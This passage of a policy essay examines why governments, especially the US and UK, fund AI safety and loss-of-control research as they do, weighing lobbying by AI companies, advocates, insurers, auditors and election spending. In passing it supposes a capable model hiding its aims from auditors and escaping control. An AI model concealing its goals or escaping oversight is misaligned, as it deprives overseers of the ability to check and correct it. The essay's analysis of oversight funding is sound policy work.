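Alignment is still a small part of British spending on AI research. UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI's £240 million for the same years equals 15% of that, and the Alignment Project's £27 million less than 2%. One of UKRI's six priorities is "Responsible and trustworthy AI", and some of that money may go to alignment, since UKRI helps fund the Alignment Project. The other five are mostly about developing AI, using it and training people for it. UKRI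 is also paying £36 million to upgrade one supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, a third more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total. Universities and companies have much more to gain from the £1.6 billion than from AISI, so the constituency view explains the split within British research better than it explains the difference between Britain and the United States.

### Other governments

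Canada's 2024 budget gave a new AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package that mostly paid for computing. Yoshua Bengio, who lives in Montreal, has warned about loss of control as prominently as anyone, so a famous advocate is evidently not enough to secure a budget like that of Britain's AISI.

Singapore set up its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million, and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. The centre also works on privacy, so only part of its money goes to AI safety. Japan set up its own AI safety institute in February 2024, inside a government agency for information technology. Several ministries share the work, so its cost is hard to isolate, but it is certainly tiny compared with the more than ¥10 trillion that Japan has promised for chips and AI by 2030.

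In 2025 the European Commission advertised six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help with AI safety. One of them covered loss of control. The European Union relies more on rules than on funding, and its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense. Comparing public budgets therefore understates what Europe does. China's main counterpart to these institutes, founded in early 2025, is an association of existing laboratories and universities. It has no single budget that outsiders can compare with AISI's, and Chinese spending on alignment could be small or quite large.

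### Whether a larger AI industry means less money for safety

The table compares, in dollars, the four institutes with the clearest budgets. Singapore is assumed to spread its money over five years, as Canada does.

| Country | $ million a year | $ per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 80 | 20 |
| Singapore | 8 | 14 |
| Canada | 7 | 3 |
| United States | 10 | 0.3 |

The United States has by far the largest AI industry and spends the least relative to its economy. Counting all of NIST's work on AI would raise the American figure to about $1.80, still less than a tenth of the British one. Including grants from the National Science Foundation and DARPA would raise it further, by an unknown amount.

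Beyond that, the pattern doesn't hold. Britain has a larger AI industry than Canada or Singapore and spends more than either. The European Union has few frontier developers, yet its €9 million would be only about 50 cents per million dollars of GDP even if it spent everything in one year. The size of a government's AI industry therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it spends, and the United States looks more like an exception than the extreme case of a trend.

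Rivalry could explain the exception without any lobbying. The United States is trying to stay ahead of China, while Britain has little hope of overtaking either and can gain influence by testing other countries' models. If so, Britain should also spend less on military AI relative to safety, and it does. In June 2025 the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous military systems during the current Parliament. Over four years that is about £1 billion a year, or 17 times AISI's basic budget. The Pentagon's 2026 request for drones and defences against them was 1,650 times CAISI's appropriation. The categories don't match exactly, and the British figure is a promise while the American one is a request, but even a tenfold error would leave the American ratio nearly ten times the British one. Britain has a powerful arms industry too, so the existence of contractors can't by itself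 explain the difference.

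## Whether loss-of-control risk is gaining a constituency

Britain raised its spending on AI safety with very little organised support. Such support matters more in Washington, where funding needs a subcommittee's votes, as it doesn't in Britain. Several groups have begun to ask for more government work on AI safety, but so far none of them clearly has all three marks of a constituency for research on loss of control: it gains from the research, knows that it gains, and can reward or punish officials.

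### AI companies

*OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026) describes a June visit to Washington by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He planned to ask Congress for a larger budget for AI testing at the Commerce Department, which is CAISI's job, and for more government scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also opposed making companies get government approval before they release a model. Required approvals could delay OpenAI's products, whereas a bigger CAISI would cost the company nothing.

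The company has also been more direct about the danger than NIST was in its budget papers. In its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI calls on the government to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Many researchers consider this one of the likelier ways for people to lose control of AI.

OpenAI therefore knows it gains a little from CAISI, and it has plenty of political influence. It probably won't use much of that influence on a $10 million budget, because it wants more valuable things from the same legislators, above all a say in the rules. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill on CAISI, offered an amendment in committee to raise the center's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because he couldn't tell exactly how much CAISI would need. A contractor that stood to receive the extra $90 million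 would have given him an estimate. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing as proof that CAISI's work was urgent.

Anthropic has put its effort into rules, and has good reason to lobby mainly about them, because they affect its business far more than CAISI's budget does. In October Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite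 it.

### Advocates and researchers

Advocacy groups have clear goals but have struggled to pay their staff. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for a licensing system for the most advanced AI and spoke openly about catastrophe. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, but it closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Hiring mistakes contributed, but donors were also wary of advocacy, partly because a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. American tax law also discourages donations to advocacy groups, since gifts to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible and many foundations can't fund them. Advocacy probably received less than 3% of AI safety funding at the time. A few rich donors could have solved the free-rider problem that Olson described, but they mostly preferred to fund research.

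Support for CAISI's budget extends beyond the safety movement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent appropriators its letter in April with signatures from Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the business software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, and ForHumanity, which writes criteria for AI audits, also signed. Some of the signatories would profit if more companies had to prove that their AI was safe. But CAISI is a minor concern for most signatories, and signing a letter takes little effort.

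Researchers who live on grants gain the most per person, but there are very few of them. If all 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 had lived in the United States and been spread evenly, each House district would have had two or three. But many live around San Francisco or London, so perhaps one or two members of Congress have enough of them as constituents to notice. Their universities employ lobbyists, but those lobbyists' first priority is defending the National Science Foundation's $8.8 billion budget.

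### Insurers

An insurer that covers AI developers or their customers loses money when an AI system does damage, so it should want systems that people can control. But the industry's first reaction was to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies, which would remove their financial reason to reduce that damage.

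Insurers that keep selling cover may well pay for safety work. Fire insurers financed what became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Private money funded both. When a danger looked too big to insure, the industry asked the government to share the losses, not to prevent them. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of any very large claims.

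Insurance payouts are also capped. A policy with a $500 million limit costs the insurer the same whether a disaster does $500 million or $5 trillion of damage. Insurers can therefore be good allies against frequent, moderate failures, but they have little at stake in the worst ones.

### Auditors

Auditors are the most promising new interest group because they would earn their living from safety checks. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December they agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor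 model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

If each company paid its auditor $10 million a year, the market would be worth $60 million, six times CAISI's appropriation, without any public money. At a 20% margin, the auditors would earn $12 million. If Congress then required 60 smaller developers to buy audits at $1 million each, that profit would double. Even counting only the first year's profit, spending $1 million on lobbying for such a law would be worthwhile if it raised the law's chance of passing by a little over eight percentage points. CAISI's requested expansion would earn all its contractors combined about $1 million in profit, so auditors would have much more reason to lobby for mandatory audits than for a larger CAISI budget.

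CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews of AI models. The company also supports a California bill to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

AI audits could become a big business while the government's own budget for AI safety stayed small. Financial auditing developed in a similar way. Congress made audits compulsory for listed American companies in the 1930s, and a large and politically active profession grew up around them. In 2002, after Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a public board to oversee auditors and paid for it with fees on listed companies rather than an appropriation.

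Some public money would probably follow, because somebody has to write the auditing standards and check that auditors apply them properly. OpenAI wants Congress to direct CAISI to build a system of independent assessors, which CAISI could hardly do with its present staff. But CAISI also tests models itself, for free, and an auditor might see a larger CAISI as a competitor.

Whether audits would help with loss of control depends on what the auditors examine. While the accord remains voluntary, the companies can largely decide that, and an auditor who displeases one risks losing one of only six customers. There is no accepted test for whether a capable model is hiding its aims, so auditors will be tempted to stick to things they can check, such as passwords and access logs. But an auditor that approved a model shortly before it escaped might not survive the scandal, just as Arthur Andersen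 did not survive its role as Enron's auditor. That risk gives auditors some reason to want public research on better tests.

### Election money on both sides

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

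Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the company gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

The table lists some of the races, with figures from Stan and from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

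| Race | AI money ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: 8.1 against Alex Bores. Public First: about 15 for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: 4.8 for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: 0.96 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: 0.5 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists: 0.6 against Buckhout in November | Buckhout lost |
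| Colorado 8th district | Public First: 0.6 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: 0.3 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Some of these sums are uncertain. White puts the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, and Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the Bores race at $21.3 million rather than about $23 million. By Sledge's count, that primary accounted for 42% of the networks' primary spending.

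Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI, and Leading the Future evidently meant to make an example of him. The primary shows that writing an AI law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising, and that the other side can now more than match it. It doesn't show that voters dislike such laws, because Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety. That same month, OpenAI proposed federal rules that would codify state laws including the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Brockman gave his own money rather than the company's, but a legislator could reasonably wonder whether his donation or OpenAI's proposal better reflects what the company wants.

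The November results are even weaker evidence about AI. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans also lost many races that had no AI money. High win rates can also mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI groups, reached a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, which they now have less reason to feel. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

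A conservative AI group spent $810,000 to help Susan Collins, whose committee writes the Senate's version of CAISI's budget, and she lost too. Both big networks were fighting over regulation, and neither seems to have rewarded or punished anyone for a vote on research funding. The safety movement now has the means to reward or punish such votes, which it didn't have when the Center for AI Policy closed.

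### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans worry about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac finding that 91% thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems.

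The wording makes these numbers look more decisive than they are. Somebody who is "somewhat" concerned about human survival may be much more concerned about rent. "Too fast" could refer to jobs, schoolwork or electricity bills as easily as to loss of control. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety guardrails when the question mentions no trade-off. It would be fairer to ask whether people would accept a cut to the weather service or the FBI to pay for more AI testing, because appropriators face that choice.

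The polls suggest that a politician who supported such research would annoy very few voters. But the worried majority would be a constituency only if they knew how their senators voted on CAISI and cared enough to act on it.

### Whether the issue moves votes

The clearest votes on AI in November were about data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) thinks anger about data centres helped shape key races. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won.

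People who live near a data centre are a constituency because they expect to lose something from it, know who approved it, and can vote that person out. But they want to stop a building, and research on controlling AI would not lower their electricity bills. Members of Congress elected on this anger may still vote for AI safety money, since it fits with what they said in the campaign. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes planned laws on both AI systems and data centres. These are mostly rules rather than funding, and some of the bills may be no more than position taking, in Mayhew's sense.

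There is almost no evidence on whether loss of control itself moves votes. The Colorado race looks best for the safety side, but $600,000 spent against a Republican in a Democratic year is weak evidence. An experiment like the one Gilens and colleagues ran on governors could help. Researchers could describe a senator who voted for or against money for AI testing and ask people how they would vote. Until then, the safest conclusion is that AI moves votes where people can see its effects on their own lives.

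### Why money might be easier to get than rules

If the companies resist regulation but don't mind research grants, advocates might do better to ask for grants. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, made this case when public interest in AI safety was low. Neither party objects to preventing cyberattacks or runaway AI, he argued, and the research is cheap. Even if alignment proved impossible, a serious attempt would give governments information they need.

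Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund, to which 11 countries with a combined GDP of about $60 trillion would contribute 1% of their public research spending. If they spend around 3% of GDP on research and their governments pay a fifth of that, the fund would receive $3.6 billion. That was nine times Fox's upper estimate of annual global spending on alignment at the time. Private funding has since grown so much that the same sum might now only double or triple the total.

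Altman's June visit fits the argument very well, since he asked for testing money and opposed required approvals in the same week. But by September, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, also asked the new Congress to set safety standards, according to Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The industry no longer resists rules in general, but it still seems to resist any that would let an official stop a release.

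A more serious problem for Fox's argument is that events have partly contradicted it. California and New York have passed safety laws for advanced AI despite opposition from parts of the industry, while CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million even though almost nobody opposes it. One reason may be that a law costs a legislature very little money and stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas someone has to ask for research money every year. Weak opposition therefore helps research funding only if someone also asks for it.

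### Who would steer the money

If companies became the main supporters of public safety research, they would probably steer it towards work that makes products more reliable, such as stopping customers from tricking a chatbot into ignoring its instructions, rather than studies that might justify a delay.

This could happen without anyone acting corruptly. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers formed a research consortium, Sematech, and the Pentagon gave it about $100 million a year. The members were supposed to develop manufacturing methods together, but they didn't want to share their best ones with competitors. So the consortium shifted its money towards the companies that supplied their equipment, which helped every member. That may have been a sensible use of the money, but the consortium chose it because it suited the members' commercial interests.

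Loose definitions would make steering easier. Fox counts protection against such tricks as alignment research, although developers already have good commercial reasons to pay for it. He also mentions tax credits for companies that do alignment work. If a developer already spends $100 million to make its products reliable and a 20% credit applies to all of that spending, taxpayers pay $20 million and get no extra research. AI companies also control access to the most capable models and employ many of the people an agency would ask for advice.

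Peer review is the safeguard with the best evidence. In Hegde and Sampat's data, lobbying had little if any effect on grants that scientists proposed unprompted, so an agency could reserve much of its money for such proposals. Independent reviewers are hard to find, because the field is small and many of its researchers work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as cryptography and aviation safety, would know less about AI but have fewer ties to its developers.

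An independent assessment of the threats would limit steering earlier, when officials decide which dangers the money is for. Whoever writes it should not receive the money. That rules out CAISI, whose informal reporting to the White House raises further doubts about its independence. The Government Accountability Office has no stake in the grants and was willing to criticise the vaccine stockpile, though it would need to hire more people who understand AI. The assessment should also rank the dangers, which the formal finding on anthrax did not do.

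Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. An agency could publish who applied, who won, what ties the reviewers had to companies, and what the research found. Disclosure can also attract supporters who want it for other reasons. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its model evaluations again, and *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, presents this as a way to keep America's competitive edge. But publicity alone may not change much. Newspapers had described Emergent's lobbying by 2007, and the company kept winning large contracts. Someone has to lose enough from the steering of funding to read the disclosures and complain, and researchers whose proposals were turned down are the most likely to do so.
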